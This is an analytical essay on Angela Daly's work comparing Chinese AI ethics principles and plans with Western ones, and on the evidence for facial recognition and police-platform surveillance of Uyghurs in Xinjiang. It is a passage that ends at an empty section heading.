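# Angela Daly on AI ethics and governance in China

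## Who Angela Daly is and what she has written about China

Angela Daly is a socio-legal scholar, meaning she studies law together with the society in which it operates. She specializes in the regulation of data and digital technologies. She worked at the Chinese University of Hong Kong (CUHK) in 2018 and 2019, where she began most of her writing on artificial intelligence in China. She and her co-authors compared the plans and ethical principles of Chinese bodies with those of the European Union, the United States, India and Australia. She also wrote, as sole author, about the use of facial recognition against the Uyghurs, a mostly Muslim people of northwest China.

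Both lines of work raise the question of what we can learn from published principles about how AI is used. If a government body publishes a principle of fairness while the same country's police run cameras that pick people out by ethnicity, the principle may be for show. It may also be sincere but weak because nobody can enforce it, or its drafters may have no say over the police. Daly leans towards the first two explanations, in one place within the same sentence, and it matters a good deal which of them the evidence supports.

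### Career

Daly studied law at Oxford, took master's degrees in Paris and at the European University Institute in Florence, and completed a doctorate at the Institute in 2015, according to the University of Dundee, where she later worked. She has worked in policy for Ofcom, the British communications regulator, and held academic posts at two Australian universities, Swinburne and Queensland University of Technology (QUT). She published two books in 2016, one on private power over online information under EU law and the other on 3D printing. She is by training a technology lawyer who compares jurisdictions. She does not specialise in Chinese law or politics, which is one reason it matters who her co-authors were.

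She has also campaigned for digital rights, such as online privacy, for about 15 years, according to Open Rights Group's profile *Angela Daly*. She sits on the advisory council of the group, a digital rights organisation. She did unpaid work for the Electronic Frontier Foundation in the US and helped to found Digital Rights Watch in Australia. According to QUT's *Dr Angela Daly*, she also chaired the international committee of the Australian Privacy Foundation.

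After a short stay in Hong Kong, Daly moved to Strathclyde University in Scotland as a senior lecturer in September 2019. In 2021 she moved to Dundee, where she became Professor of Law and Technology. The Academy of Social Sciences elected her a fellow in autumn 2025 and afterwards still listed Dundee as her most recent post in *Professor Angela Daly*. She is now Professor of Law in the School of Law and Justice at the University of Newcastle in Australia, according to the university's staff page, *Ms Angela Daly*.

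### The texts and their authors

Daly's work on China grew out of "Governing the Future", a CUHK research grant she held for 2018–2019 to study how the major jurisdictions were dealing with AI, law and ethics. Digital Asia Hub (2018) listed her in its programme for a January 2019 conference, with a talk on human rights and AI subtitled "An Ethical Turn?". The Indian lawyer Vidushi Marda, soon to be a co-author, was scheduled to speak in the same session. On 20 and 21 June, CUHK's law faculty held a workshop on the global governance of AI, followed on the second evening by a public seminar announced as *Governing Artificial Intelligence* (CUHK Faculty of Law, 2019).

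The main joint text, a report called *Artificial Intelligence Governance and Ethics*, is dated a week later, 28 June 2019. Citations often give 4 July, the date of the version on the research repository SSRN. In the report, Daly, Hagendorff and six colleagues surveyed what governments, companies and some other bodies had published on the subject. The eight came from several disciplines. Thilo Hagendorff is a media and technology ethicist at Tübingen, Monique Mann then worked on police technology and surveillance at QUT, and Ben Wagner directed a privacy laboratory in Vienna. Marda led research on AI for the human rights organisation ARTICLE 19. Saskia Witteborn, a scholar of migration, was Daly's colleague at CUHK. Wei Wang was a doctoral student in law at the University of Hong Kong, and Li Hui was a research fellow at the Shanghai Institute for Science of Science.

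They acknowledge that they chose countries they already knew, that the survey is a snapshot, and that it leaves out Africa, Latin America, the Middle East, Russia and Indigenous views of AI, among other gaps. They published quickly because the field was moving fast. Mainland China and Hong Kong together take up about two pages.

Who drafted those two pages is unknown, since the authors sign the whole report jointly and no section separately. Li Hui is an obvious candidate. His biography in the report says he "regularly participates in the formulation of Chinese government strategies and plans on AI". That experience would help him explain how such documents come about better than an outsider could, but it also gives him a stake in how they are perceived. The biography names none of the plans, so it is unclear whether he worked on any that the report describes. Wang is another candidate. In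 a separate essay, *Reflecting on Chinese Artificial Intelligence and National Responsible Innovation*, Wang added comments on the earlier history of China's AI policy and traced the essay to the joint report and the workshop. Whoever drafted the China section, it would be wrong to quote it as Daly's personal view of Chinese policy.

The text Daly wrote alone, *Algorithmic oppression with Chinese characteristics*, appeared four months later, on 29 October 2019, in *Global Information Society Watch* (GISWatch), a collection of civil society reports. In five pages, it contrasts accounts of surveillance in Xinjiang, the Uyghurs' home region, with the principles that Chinese bodies had begun to publish. It lists her affiliation as CUHK, although she had already left for Scotland. Mann and Marda commented on a draft, as did Jing Bei, a research assistant on the joint report.

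Daly, Hagendorff and colleagues then turned the joint report into a book chapter, *AI, Governance and Ethics*, which they describe as a revised and updated version. Witteborn is no longer an author, which leaves seven. The chapter appeared in *Constitutional Challenges in the Algorithmic Society* (Cambridge University Press, 2022), edited by Micklitz, Pollicino and colleagues. The authors last consulted most of their online sources in June 2020, so the chapter is best read as an account of the position in mid-2020. Its China section is fuller than the report's and draws directly on Chinese-language documents, whereas the report relied largely on English translations and English-language news.

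Neither version of the China section mentions Xinjiang. This is partly because the authors set out to cover initiatives presented as AI governance or AI ethics, and police cameras are not. Yet the chapter's section on India does cover police cameras, describing a planned national facial recognition system and the use of the technology on protesters in Delhi. The authors don't explain the difference. It may depend on who wrote which section, but nothing in print confirms or rules this out. Someone who read only the joint work would learn a fair amount about Chinese principles but nothing about Xinjiang, the case that tests them hardest.

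The last piece is more theoretical. In *AI Ethics Needs Good Data*, Daly, Devitt and Mann (2021) criticise the whole genre of AI ethics principles and propose an alternative they call Good Data. They wrote the piece for a University of Westminster Press collection, when S. Kate Devitt was at the University of Queensland. It mentions China only in passing, but is relevant here for its general argument about what principles can and cannot do. Daly had also given a talk on the same theme soon after joining Strathclyde, which the University of Aberdeen advertised as *AI, Ethics and Global Governance*.

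### GISWatch and the advocacy report

The Association for Progressive Communications (APC), an international network of civil society organisations, produces GISWatch with partners. The first edition, published in 2007, had 26 country reports. APC (2010) describes the series as an annual check on progress towards an inclusive information society. Each edition has a theme, and the 2019 theme was AI and its implications for human rights, social justice and development. APC launched that edition at the Internet Governance Forum, an international meeting on internet policy.

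In *About*, the organisers of the GISWatch series say they want to give civil society a voice and hold governments to their commitments. Contributors may be activists, journalists or academics. They receive a fee and a template, write around 2,300 words, and go through what the organisers call substantial editing. Every country report has to end with "Action steps", which are practical proposals for campaigners.

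A comparative survey such as the 2019 report covers roughly the same questions for each jurisdiction, which makes gaps easy to see. India, for example, was the only large jurisdiction in the sample that had published no AI ethics principles. But two pages on a country leave room for little besides documents. An advocacy writer instead starts from a harm and gathers evidence relevant to it. Daly's piece can therefore establish that particular uses of facial recognition exist, if her sources are sound, but it cannot show how typical they are of AI in China as a whole, and she does not attempt an estimate.

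Even so, Daly's GISWatch piece is not careless. It has more than forty notes, though they cite English-language journalism and scholarship rather than her own fieldwork, so its reliability depends on the reporters and researchers she cites. Daly calls for an end to the mass surveillance of Uyghurs, for other countries to block exports of technology that companies may have developed in Xinjiang, and for a worldwide ban on facial recognition. The demand to end surveillance follows fairly directly from what she reports. The proposed ban needs further argument, because evidence of one government's abuse does not by itself show that every use is unacceptable.

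### The Uyghurs and Xinjiang

The Uyghurs speak a Turkic language, and most of them live in the Xinjiang Uyghur Autonomous Region in northwest China, close to Tibet, Afghanistan and Kashmir. Some people call the territory East Turkestan. Its capital is Urumqi. The Uyghurs have much in common with their Central Asian neighbours in religion and culture, but the Qing Dynasty annexed their territory in 1755. After two brief periods of independence in the twentieth century, it became part of the People's Republic in 1949.

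Xinjiang has a separatist movement. In her GISWatch piece, Daly also mentions the 2009 riots in Urumqi between Uyghurs and Han Chinese, the country's majority, and a series of attacks by Uyghurs on Han Chinese since 2000. Human Rights Watch (2019) reported that 13 million Uyghurs and other Turkic Muslims lived in the region, and that the government had subjected them to mass arbitrary detention and forced political indoctrination since late 2016.

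### The main terms

Facial recognition software matches a face to an identity or sorts faces into categories such as ethnic group. A station gate uses matching when it opens because a traveller's face fits the photograph on an identity card. A camera system that marks a passer-by as "Uyghur" is sorting, and it can do so without identifying the person. Wrong matches harm individuals, whereas sorting by ethnicity can do harm even when the software makes no mistakes, because the police act on the category itself.

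Daly uses the term algorithmic oppression for the way automated systems reinforce racial or other inequality. She takes the idea from Safiya Noble, whose book *Algorithms of Oppression* (2018) concerns racism in the results of American search engines. The idea changes somewhat when applied to China, because a search engine can reproduce prejudice without anyone at the company asking for it, whereas Daly describes the targeting of an ethnic group in Xinjiang as explicit.

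An AI ethics statement is a list of principles that AI should follow, usually voluntary, published by a government, company or research body. One example is the Beijing AI Principles, which a Beijing research academy issued in May 2019. Daly and colleagues, following the scholar Elettra Bietti, point out that debates about AI have tied the word "ethics" to these mostly non-binding lists, although it also has its ordinary meaning of right and wrong. Daly uses both senses in the GISWatch piece. She calls the surveillance of Uyghurs unethical outright, a judgement that does not depend on the statements having any value, and she also argues that the surveillance appears to breach the fairness clauses of two Chinese statements.

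A principle is enforceable if a court or regulator can make someone obey it or punish a breach. In May 2019 San Francisco adopted a legally binding ban on the use of facial recognition by its own agencies, including the police. Australia's AI Ethics Principles, which include fairness and privacy, are entirely voluntary, so a company doesn't break the law just by ignoring them, though the same conduct may break a privacy law or some other law. Daly and colleagues point out in the 2019 report that existing law already covers much of what AI developers do.

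Ethics washing means using ethics statements to appear responsible, or to avoid regulation, while unethical uses continue. Daly and her co-authors take the term from a 2018 essay by Ben Wagner, one of the eight co-authors. Their European example is the expert group that drafted the EU's ethics guidelines for AI. One of its members, the philosopher Thomas Metzinger, accused it of ethics washing in 2019 after the final text dropped the "red lines", which were to be non-negotiable bans on certain uses of AI.

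The definition covers two accusations that need different evidence. To show that a statement is window dressing, a critic must find conduct that contradicts it and link that conduct to the people who made the statement. To show that a statement serves to avoid regulation, the critic needs evidence that binding rules were expected and that the statement helped delay or prevent them.

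## What the Chinese plans and ethics statements say, and how they compare with Western ones

For the 2019 report, Daly and colleagues summarised published documents country by country and ended with what they call "tentative reflections". They did not interview the people who drafted the documents or test whether any ministry, police force or company followed them. In the later chapter, they focused mostly on government initiatives and asked how far each was legally enforceable.

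Published documents show who promised what, and when, but they reveal much less about how much a promise matters inside the government that made it. The choice of countries also limits the comparison, because the authors could not tell whether a phrase that looks distinctively Chinese beside European and American texts would look ordinary beside Russian or Brazilian ones. Translation is a further problem for the Chinese documents, since the English versions differ from the originals and from each other.

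### The 2017 AI plan

China's State Council, the country's cabinet, issued its AI plan on 20 July 2017. The plan is mainly an industrial strategy with three deadlines. According to the *Full Translation* (2017) by DigiChina, a project that translates Chinese technology policy, China aimed to keep pace with the leading countries by 2020, lead the world in some technologies by 2025, and become the world's "primary AI innovation center" by 2030. The State Council expected the core AI industry to exceed 150 billion yuan by 2020 and 1 trillion yuan by 2030.

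The State Council also set a target for rules at each deadline. It wanted the first ethical norms and regulations, in some areas, by 2020, an initial system of laws, norms and policies by 2025, and a more complete one by 2030. Daly and colleagues mention only the 2025 target, but the ethics statements of 2019 appeared about when the State Council had said the first norms were due. They also treat a leading role in international standards as part of the 2025 goal. The State Council does encourage Chinese companies to join or lead the writing of such standards, but it sets no date.

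The plan's section on law concerns rules "that promote the development of AI". Its drafters wanted safety regulations for self-driving cars and service robots soon, so that companies could use the technology. They also asked for research on privacy and on civil and criminal liability, for a system to trace who is responsible when something goes wrong, and for tougher discipline against data abuse. The plan therefore includes restraints, mostly as conditions for healthy growth.

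At one point the chapter makes the plan sound more advanced than it was. Daly and colleagues say its proposals include an "ethical multi-level adjudicative structure", which suggests some kind of tribunal. DigiChina's translation has "judgment structure", in a sentence about research on AI behaviour and ethics, so the phrase seems more likely to mean a scheme for reasoning about moral questions.

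### The statements of 2019

Three Chinese bodies published AI ethics statements within four weeks of each other, just as Daly and her co-authors were finishing their report. The first was the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence's *Beijing Artificial Intelligence Principles*, which gives its release date as 25 May 2019. Xinhua's *Beijing publishes AI ethical standards, calls for int'l cooperation* (2019) appeared the next day. Some English accounts date the principles to 28 May. The chapter gives the correct month in its main text but February in a footnote.

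There are fifteen principles: seven on research and development, three on use and five on governance. The 2019 report picks out four themes, all from the governance group:

- unemployment
- cooperation to avoid a "malicious AI race"
- rules that keep up with the technology
- the long-term risks of artificial general intelligence (AI as versatile as a person) and of superintelligence, which would far surpass people

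The academy went further on unemployment than the report suggests. Besides research on how people and AI can work together, it asked for caution in promoting applications that could have "huge impacts on human employment". The report describes a commitment to preventive policy on long-term risk, but the academy only encouraged continuous research and said that strategic designs "should be considered". The report also omits the principles most relevant to surveillance, under which developers should respect privacy, dignity and freedom and reduce discrimination.

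TechNode, a news site on Chinese technology, judged the Beijing principles more substantial than those the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, had issued days earlier. It thought the drafters were probably sincere, but found the text hard to take seriously given the government's surveillance of ethnic minorities.

The Joint Pledge followed on 31 May, issued by the Artificial Intelligence Industry Alliance. A group led by a research academy under the industry ministry had launched the alliance, which had more than 250 regular members. Its leading members included Baidu, Alibaba, Tencent and Huawei. The pledge was a draft, open for comment until 30 June, and it was unclear whether every member would sign a final version.

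Daly and her co-authors call the wording fairly generic. They cite Graham Webster, who edited the translation, as saying that "secure/safe and controllable" and "self-discipline" fit wider trends in Chinese digital policy. The translation uses both "secure" and "safe" because the Chinese word *anquan* covers both security, such as protection against attack, and safety, such as a machine not malfunctioning.

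Parts of the pledge are more specific than "generic" implies. In the *Translation* (2019) of the draft by New America, an American think tank, Article 9 commits signatories to keep testing algorithms so that they do not discriminate by race, gender, nationality, age or religious belief. Under Article 10, signatories would carry out ethical reviews and gradually build up industry supervision. The technology adviser Danit Gal, in an essay for the British innovation foundation Nesta, considers Article 10 unique among AI principles worldwide and a real step towards enforcement, provided that the pledge took effect. That seems generous, since the draft has no penalties and does not say who would do the reviews. The alliance continued to rely on self-regulation. According to AGORA's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Commitments (China AI Industry Alliance)* (2024), Alibaba, Baidu, Huawei, Tencent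 and others later committed to having safety teams and testing their models rigorously.

Of these statements, the Governance Principles of 17 June had the closest ties to the state. The office that carries out the 2017 AI plan had set up the expert committee behind them. The 2019 report describes the committee as researchers at Chinese universities, but the list in New America's *Translation* (2019) of the principles includes Zhou Bowen of the online retailer JD.com and Yin Qi of the facial recognition company Megvii. The chapter leaves out the report's description. Zeng Yi, the lead drafter of the Beijing AI Principles, was also a member, which may help explain why the two texts are so alike.

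The committee's eight principles are harmony, fairness, inclusion, privacy, safety and controllability, shared responsibility, open collaboration and agile governance. Daly and her co-authors quote the English version on China Daily's website, *Governance Principles for the New Generation Artificial Intelligence* (2019), which a footnote in the chapter misdates to 2020. It differs in several places from the Chinese text, *新一代人工智能治理原则* (2019). In the English, developers should eliminate discrimination "as much as possible", a qualification missing from the Chinese. The English is stricter on privacy, since it would prohibit the theft and leaking of personal data, while the Chinese has only "oppose" (反对). Where the English has "human rights", the Chinese has 人类权益, roughly "the rights and interests of humanity", instead of the usual term, 人权. Because the English is firmer in one place and softer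 in another, loose translation explains the differences better than an attempt to impress foreigners would. Still, the Chinese text is the better starting point for anyone who wants to hold Chinese bodies to the principles.

Companies also had principles. Under Tencent's, AI should be available, reliable, comprehensible and controllable. Jason Si, who chaired the company's research institute, set out its approach in a speech in December 2018. TechNode called this the most comprehensive public discussion of AI principles from China, but said it was still too vague to persuade a sceptic. Daly and her co-authors could find no internal board at Tencent to review its AI work. In the chapter they add that the news app Toutiao had a committee that partly filled this role.

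### Agile governance

Daly and her co-authors single out agile governance as a possibly new idea in the Governance Principles. In the Chinese text, the committee asks developers and others to respect the way AI develops and to find and resolve risks promptly while promoting innovation. The committee also calls for better technical tools and management, attention to a product's whole life cycle, and research on the dangers of more advanced AI.

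Suppose a bank's face-matching system starts rejecting customers from one ethnic group. The legislature could pass a law on biometric errors, but that might take years. Under agile governance, a regulator or the bank would look for such faults while the system is running and correct them through a technical standard, an official notice or a software change. The committee did not specify the means or who would have to act.

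Daly and colleagues explain the idea by saying that a law can take so long to pass in China that the technology has changed by then. This is plausible, but the committee did not mention slow legislation. China Daily's reporter presented the principles as a framework for lawmakers as well as scientists (Zhang 2019, *New principles in place for future AI growth*), so the committee was probably not trying to do without legislation.

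The EU's expert group on AI had used a similar phrase, "agile policy-making". Daly and her co-authors say the group used it in connection with the regulatory sandbox and did not make agility one of the principles in its guidelines. In a sandbox, a regulator lets a firm try out a product under supervision, often with some rules relaxed. This lets officials learn before they settle the rules, whereas the Chinese committee was concerned with resolving problems as they arise.

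That last difference is clear enough, but the difference in meaning is smaller than Daly and her co-authors suggest. A sandbox is also a way to catch problems early, and in 2017 the State Council had called for local experiments with AI policy and regulation. The idea was not entirely new in China either, since three weeks earlier the Beijing AI Principles had recommended "adaptive revisions" of policies and regulations as the technology develops.

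In the chapter, Daly and colleagues write of an "agile governance model" that is carrying AI ethics from industrial standards onto the agenda of national and provincial legislatures. The term previously described a way of coping with slow legislation, but here it describes a route to legislation. Both could be true if officials first try out a remedy and then legislate, but Daly and colleagues do not make that connection.

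Wang, the co-author who wrote the companion essay, had expected the central government to avoid detailed guidelines for fear of burdening the industry, and the internet giants to draw up the practical rules. The forecast about the government soon proved wrong. In September 2021 the same expert committee issued norms with 18 specific requirements to refine and implement the Governance Principles, according to the science ministry's *《新一代人工智能伦理规范》发布* (2021). Binding rules followed.

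### The five-way comparison

In 2019 Daly and her co-authors judged the EU and China the most advanced of the large jurisdictions in considering the ethics of AI. Because they surveyed documents, they could compare only published activity. A year later they found that the United States was catching up. The table shows the position in mid-2020, as they describe it.

| Jurisdiction | Main government documents | Legal force | Attitude to other countries |
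|---|---|---|---|
| China | 2017 AI plan; state-backed ethics statements of 2019 | Statements not binding; some first steps into law | Cooperation, with world leadership by 2030 |
| EU | Expert group's ethics guidelines (April 2019); White Paper (February 2020) | Guidelines not binding; White Paper proposes duties for "high risk" uses | Export of European values |
| United States | Executive order (February 2019); draft regulatory principles (January 2020) | Order binds federal agencies | Protection of "American values"; open foreign markets |
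| India | National AI strategy (2018); no ethics principles | No specific framework for AI | Founding member of the Global Partnership on AI |
| Australia | Eight AI Ethics Principles | Voluntary | Follows principles from larger countries |

The 2019 report found calls for global collaboration "notably" in the Chinese initiatives, and contrasted them with the Trump administration's "America First" approach, which seemed to want to devise principles at home and then share them with everyone else. The chapter draws a weaker contrast. It attributes calls for collaboration to "all of these actors" and cites the European Commission's declared wish to "export its values across the world" alongside the American approach.

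The change was an improvement, because the earlier contrast compared different kinds of document. The American order is a strategy for keeping the American AI industry ahead, and its nearest Chinese equivalent is the 2017 AI plan. In that plan, the State Council calls AI "a new focus of international competition" and wants Chinese technical standards to help sell Chinese products overseas, which is similar to the American aim of opening foreign markets.

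The Chinese ethics statements are more conciliatory, but they were partly addressed to foreigners. Zeng Yi told Xinhua that the Beijing principles reflected a "willingness to create a dialogue with the international society".

Cooperation can also mean different things. Daly and her co-authors read the Governance Principles as offering "full respect" for AI development in other countries. In the Chinese text, the respect is for each country's AI governance principles and practices. A government could use that wording both to welcome common standards and to reject criticism of its own practice. Chinese officials have continued to call for cooperation, for example in Xinhua's *China's Action Plan for Global Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2025). An initiative that China Daily reported in April 2026 likewise combines "common human values" with respect for different social systems.

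Transparency, explainability, accountability and privacy appear in statements from almost everywhere. Hagendorff, one of the co-authors, suggests this is because engineers can put many of the common principles into mathematical form more easily than others. Drafters may also have borrowed from earlier statements, and a footnote in the chapter supports this explanation. China's National AI Standardization Group drew on the Asilomar principles from the US, the Montréal Declaration and the guidelines of a Japanese AI society, among others, for its April 2019 report on ethical risks.

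Daly and her co-authors warn that different cultural, legal and philosophical understandings may lie behind the shared words. They left the point for future work in 2019, and they repeat it in the chapter without pursuing it. One could start with the Chinese phrase for rights and interests, or with the idea of harmony, which Gal discusses in her essay for Nesta. She finds the Chinese statements largely in line with international ones, but traces their talk of harmony to a Chinese philosophical idea of living things evolving together instead of competing, here extended to people and machines.

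Scholars in China have also asked what such documents are for. Zhang, Zeng and Liu (2023), in *中国式治理现代化视域下的人工智能治理*, treat AI governance as part of the modernisation of the state, in which new ideas come first and institutions and capabilities follow. On this view a list of principles is an early stage of governance, whereas a critic of ethics washing would suspect that it is a substitute for governance. Liu and Yang (2025), in *中国人工智能治理政策的结构特征与优化路径*, quantitatively analysed policy texts from 2017 to 2024 and concluded that hard law dominates and softer constraints are too weak. This is nearly the opposite of what Daly and her co-authors found in 2019, though Liu and Yang's sample includes laws and regulations and covers five more years.

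### From the report to the chapter

The chapter's China section focuses more on institutions than on statements. Wang's essay had already covered some of the new material, including a January 2018 white paper on technical standards for AI. The white paper signalled the creation of the standardization group and an expert panel, and Tencent, Huawei and Siemens China were among the companies that advised on ethics. The group's 2019 risk report proposed two guidelines: AI should ultimately serve human welfare, and accountability for developing and deploying it should be clear.

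Daly and colleagues also add examples meant to show ethics turning into law. They cite two court decisions from 2019 on whether AI can count as the creator of a work for copyright purposes. The Beijing Internet Court held that only works by human authors qualify, and a court in Shenzhen reached the opposite conclusion. The cases show that Chinese judges were dealing with AI, but they concern property law, and Daly and colleagues give no evidence that any ethics statement influenced the judges.

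A draft regulation from the Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator, is better evidence. It would have required platforms to label AI-generated news, blog posts and comments, turning a general wish for transparency into a duty. The authors present it as a response to deepfakes, although most of the items they quote are text. Their footnote is only an "Ibid." that refers back to the copyright cases, so a reader cannot use it to trace the draft.

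The revision also omits the four themes from the Beijing AI Principles, and so no longer mentions unemployment or superintelligence in the Chinese debate. It no longer covers Hong Kong, where the privacy commissioner had issued an ethical framework in 2018 to supplement the city's binding privacy law.

The chapter's discussion of India goes beyond policy documents. The authors apply the Indian Supreme Court's test for limits on privacy to the planned police facial recognition system and conclude that the system fails. They also report the home minister's statement that the technology had identified over a thousand "rioters". The China sections contain no comparable test and leave out Xinjiang.

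Yet in the 2017 AI plan, which both texts summarise, the State Council calls for biometric identification technology, "intelligent security and police products" (DigiChina's translation) and a monitoring platform for needs that include criminal investigation and anti-terrorism. The plan thus covered both the ministries that were to produce ethical norms for AI and those that were to build it into police work.

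## The evidence on facial recognition and surveillance in Xinjiang

Two years after the State Council called for biometric technology in police products, Daly described in her GISWatch piece how the police were using it. She covers camera networks across China, then Xinjiang and the companies working there, and finally other provinces and exports. Her main subject is facial recognition, used either to match faces or to sort them by ethnicity. But the authorities also flag behaviour they consider suspicious, sometimes using only phone records or electricity meter readings. Daly does not always specify whether she means matching, sorting or flagging, and the evidence is stronger for some of these than for others.

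### Cameras and camps

Daly starts with Skynet, a government programme of video surveillance in public places that was reportedly complete by 2017. Following the scholar Xiao Qiang, she calls it the largest of its kind in the world and reports that it registers a passer-by's gender, clothing and height. A newer programme, Sharp Eyes, extends the cameras to rural areas. Human Rights Watch's *China's Algorithms of Repression* (2019) cites a market research estimate of 176 million surveillance cameras in China in 2016. The estimate includes private cameras and does not show how many could recognise faces.

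In Xinjiang the authorities combined surveillance with mass detention. Daly writes that the state had interned up to a million people, citing the researcher Adrian Zenz and a New York Times report by Paul Mozur. Later she gives the figure as "at least tens of thousands", citing a different article by Zenz. The figures are compatible, since one is a maximum and the other a minimum, but she doesn't explain the gap. Human Rights Watch considered estimates of up to a million credible. The anthropologist Darren Byler later put the number as high as 1.5 million in a Newlines Institute article, *The Global Implications of “Re-education” Technologies in Northwest China*. The Chinese government first denied that the camps existed, then called them vocational training centres offering an alternative to religious extremism, according to the Hong Kong Free Press article *Alibaba dismayed that Alibaba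 Cloud developed feature allowing firms to identify Uighur* (2020).

The government also says that surveillance has made the region safer. There had been serious violence in Xinjiang, including the Urumqi riots of 2009, in which nearly 200 people died, and the bombing of a market in the city in 2014. In March 2019 the government claimed to have arrested nearly 13,000 terrorists there in five years. But Human Rights Watch objects that Chinese law defines terrorism and extremism so broadly that people can be punished for an "abnormal" beard. The number of arrests is therefore a poor guide to the number of violent plots.

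### Matching faces to names

According to Daly, Urumqi's railway station was the first to use fully automated gates with facial recognition, in 2016. She cites a study by James Leibold, a scholar of ethnic policy in China, who also names a Shenzhen company, Taisau, as a supplier of smart gates for public places across the region. Drawing on interviews, Byler writes in the Newlines Institute article that by the end of 2017, Uyghurs and Kazakhs could not enter a bank or shopping mall without a scan comparing their face with their identity card. One Kazakh woman told him she was scanned more than ten times on an average day. Guards often waved Han people through. Because the guards sort people by ethnicity themselves, the software at such a checkpoint need not do so.

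Daly cites over $290 million in Xinjiang contracts for Hikvision, a camera maker based in Hangzhou, the largest figure Daly gives for any company. It comes from IPVM, an American research firm that covers the surveillance industry. The total includes other equipment as well as facial recognition, so it is a better measure of Hikvision's involvement than of the use of any one technology. Biometric Update's *Hikvision providing nearly one thousand facial recognition cameras for surveillance system* reports that IPVM also found a tender for facial recognition cameras at the entrances of 967 mosques in one county. Hikvision has denied "any inappropriate actions in Xinjiang".

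Daly's account of another company, SenseNets, needs correcting. She writes that it provided a database, seen by New York Times reporters, with facial recognition records and identity scans for about 2.5 million people, mostly in Urumqi. According to the original article by Chris Buckley and Paul Mozur, reprinted on the Pulitzer Prizes' *Finalist* page, SenseNets had only stored the database online, and a Dutch security researcher, Victor Gevers, found it unsecured. That makes it better evidence than a sales demonstration, since the company had no chance to embellish it. Gevers said the records indicated about 10,000 checkpoints in Urumqi, which made more than six million identifications in 24 hours.

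Daly also reports, citing a newsletter by Jeffrey Ding, that the start-ups SenseTime and Megvii supplied surveillance operations in Xinjiang. The evidence about SenseTime is stronger. According to the Newlines Institute article, a SenseTime spokesperson said that the company's software was in use there and had received "some good feedback". The article originally attributed this admission to Megvii and was later corrected. In May 2019, Human Rights Watch reported that a police app in Xinjiang used Megvii's Face++ software to compare faces. It withdrew the claim, which Daly did not repeat, after Megvii objected and it confirmed that the Face++ code in the app did not work.

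### Sorting faces by ethnicity

Daly cites a 2017 conference paper in which researchers in Xinjiang presented a database of minority faces, as part of work on distinguishing "Uyghur" features. The paper shows that academics were working on ethnic classification, but not that the police used the results. She also cites CloudWalk, a company that advertised software able to recognise "sensitive" groups. Mozur's report, which Best Practice AI reposted, gives CloudWalk's own example, in which the system alerts the police if one Uyghur lives in a neighbourhood and six appear there within 20 days. This combines ethnic classification with a rule about behaviour. The example comes from CloudWalk's marketing, and the product may have done less than the company promised.

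Mozur's report contained stronger evidence, which came from outside Xinjiang. Hong Kong Free Press' *Authorities using facial recognition tech track Uighur Muslims across China* (2019) reports that police were sorting faces in wealthy eastern cities such as Hangzhou and Wenzhou, and that the authorities in one city in central China had scanned residents' faces 500,000 times in a month to check whether they were Uyghurs. The China Project's *‘Automated racism’* (2019) notes that almost two dozen police departments in 16 provinces and regions had sought the technology since 2018. Daly uses only the finding about the eastern cities.

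Government tenders have since added detail. Healy (2021), in evidence to the Uyghur Tribunal, an unofficial inquiry, quotes one from Suqian, in Jiangsu province, that required cameras to analyse whether passers-by were Uyghurs, along with their age, their gender and whether they wore glasses. He calls such requirements commonplace even outside Xinjiang. Tenders are good evidence of what officials wanted, because officials wrote them to tell suppliers what to deliver, but they are not evidence of how well the software worked.

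According to BioEdge, a spokesman for the Chinese Foreign Ministry told CNBC that facial recognition measures "are not targeting any particular ethnic groups". This is hard to reconcile with tenders that name an ethnic group. The Ministry of Public Security did not answer Mozur's request for comment.

Daly's statement, taken from Mozur, that Hikvision phased out its option to identify minorities in 2018 now looks doubtful. In December 2022 a county on the island of Hainan bought a Hikvision product whose "Standard Configuration" included Uyghur detection, according to a contract described in The China Project's *Hikvision still sells Uyghur-tracking surveillance cameras, and they use NVIDIA chips* (2023). Hikvision has repeatedly said that it dropped the function. The contract doesn't prove that the county ever switched it on, but it suggests that Hikvision was still offering it in 2022.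 IPVM had earlier found that the company's software recognised only two ethnic groups, Han and Uyghur, which suggests that it was designed to pick out Uyghurs.

Other companies had worked on similar functions. Huawei and Megvii tested a "Uyghur alarm" together, according to a confidential document that IPVM found on Huawei's website and described in *Huawei / Megvii Uyghur Alarms* (2020). Huawei deleted the document after IPVM asked about it. The Next Web (2021) reported that a Huawei patent application from July 2018 lists "race (Han, Uighur)" among the attributes for identifying pedestrians. Neither the test nor the patent application shows that the police used the technology. Alibaba's cloud division had also developed such a feature, but Alibaba said it would not permit the use of its technology "to target or identify specific ethnic groups".

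### How the police platform works

Daly cites the best account of how the authorities flag behaviour only in a footnote. In it, Human Rights Watch analyses a mobile app that connects officials to the Integrated Joint Operations Platform (IJOP), one of the main surveillance systems in Xinjiang. China Electronics Technology Group Corporation (CETC), a state-owned military contractor, built the platform through its subsidiaries. Human Rights Watch obtained a copy of the app and had Cure53, a security company in Berlin, reverse engineer it. Because they had no password and did not connect to the police servers, they could reconstruct many of the screens and the questions officials had to answer, but not the central system's calculations.

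The platform collects data from cameras, some with facial recognition, and from checkpoints, petrol stations and electricity meters. Devices called "wifi sniffers" collect the unique addresses of nearby phones and computers. During home visits or street stops, officials enter much of the rest, including people's height, blood type, religious status and contacts abroad. The police can link all this to a person's national identity number.

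Much of the system seems to run on simple "if a, then b" rules. At a petrol station, for example, equipment reads the car's number plate and the driver swipes an identity card. If the driver is not the registered owner, the platform alerts an official, who has to find out why, choose a reason from a menu and decide whether the police should investigate further. An unusual electricity bill also prompts a visit, and the menu of explanations includes renovation, new appliances and being a farmer.

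Other grounds for suspicion include staying abroad "for too long", having a phone that has gone "off-grid", and using any of 51 internet tools, among them WhatsApp. The app also lists 36 types of people for special attention. Some are religious, such as unofficial imams and people who went on pilgrimage to Mecca without state permission. Another type is people who seldom use their front door. Most of the criteria don't mention ethnicity or religion, and Human Rights Watch concluded that the system collects data on everyone in Xinjiang. But Buckley and Mozur found that the authorities generally ignored Han residents. Both findings can be right if the authorities collect some data on everyone but stop and question mainly Muslims.

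When a checkpoint recognises someone of interest by face, identity card or phone, the app's code allows for collecting more information, holding the person for questioning or arresting them immediately. A man whom Human Rights Watch calls Alim set off an alarm at the entrance to a shopping mall after his release from a police detention centre. The police advised him to stay away from public places.

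Facial recognition plays a fairly small part in the platform. The app uses it to compare a person with an identity photograph, and Human Rights Watch could not tell whether the central system did any advanced analysis. The platform is therefore strong evidence of automated policing but weaker evidence of AI, the subject of Daly's piece.

### From a flag to a detention camp

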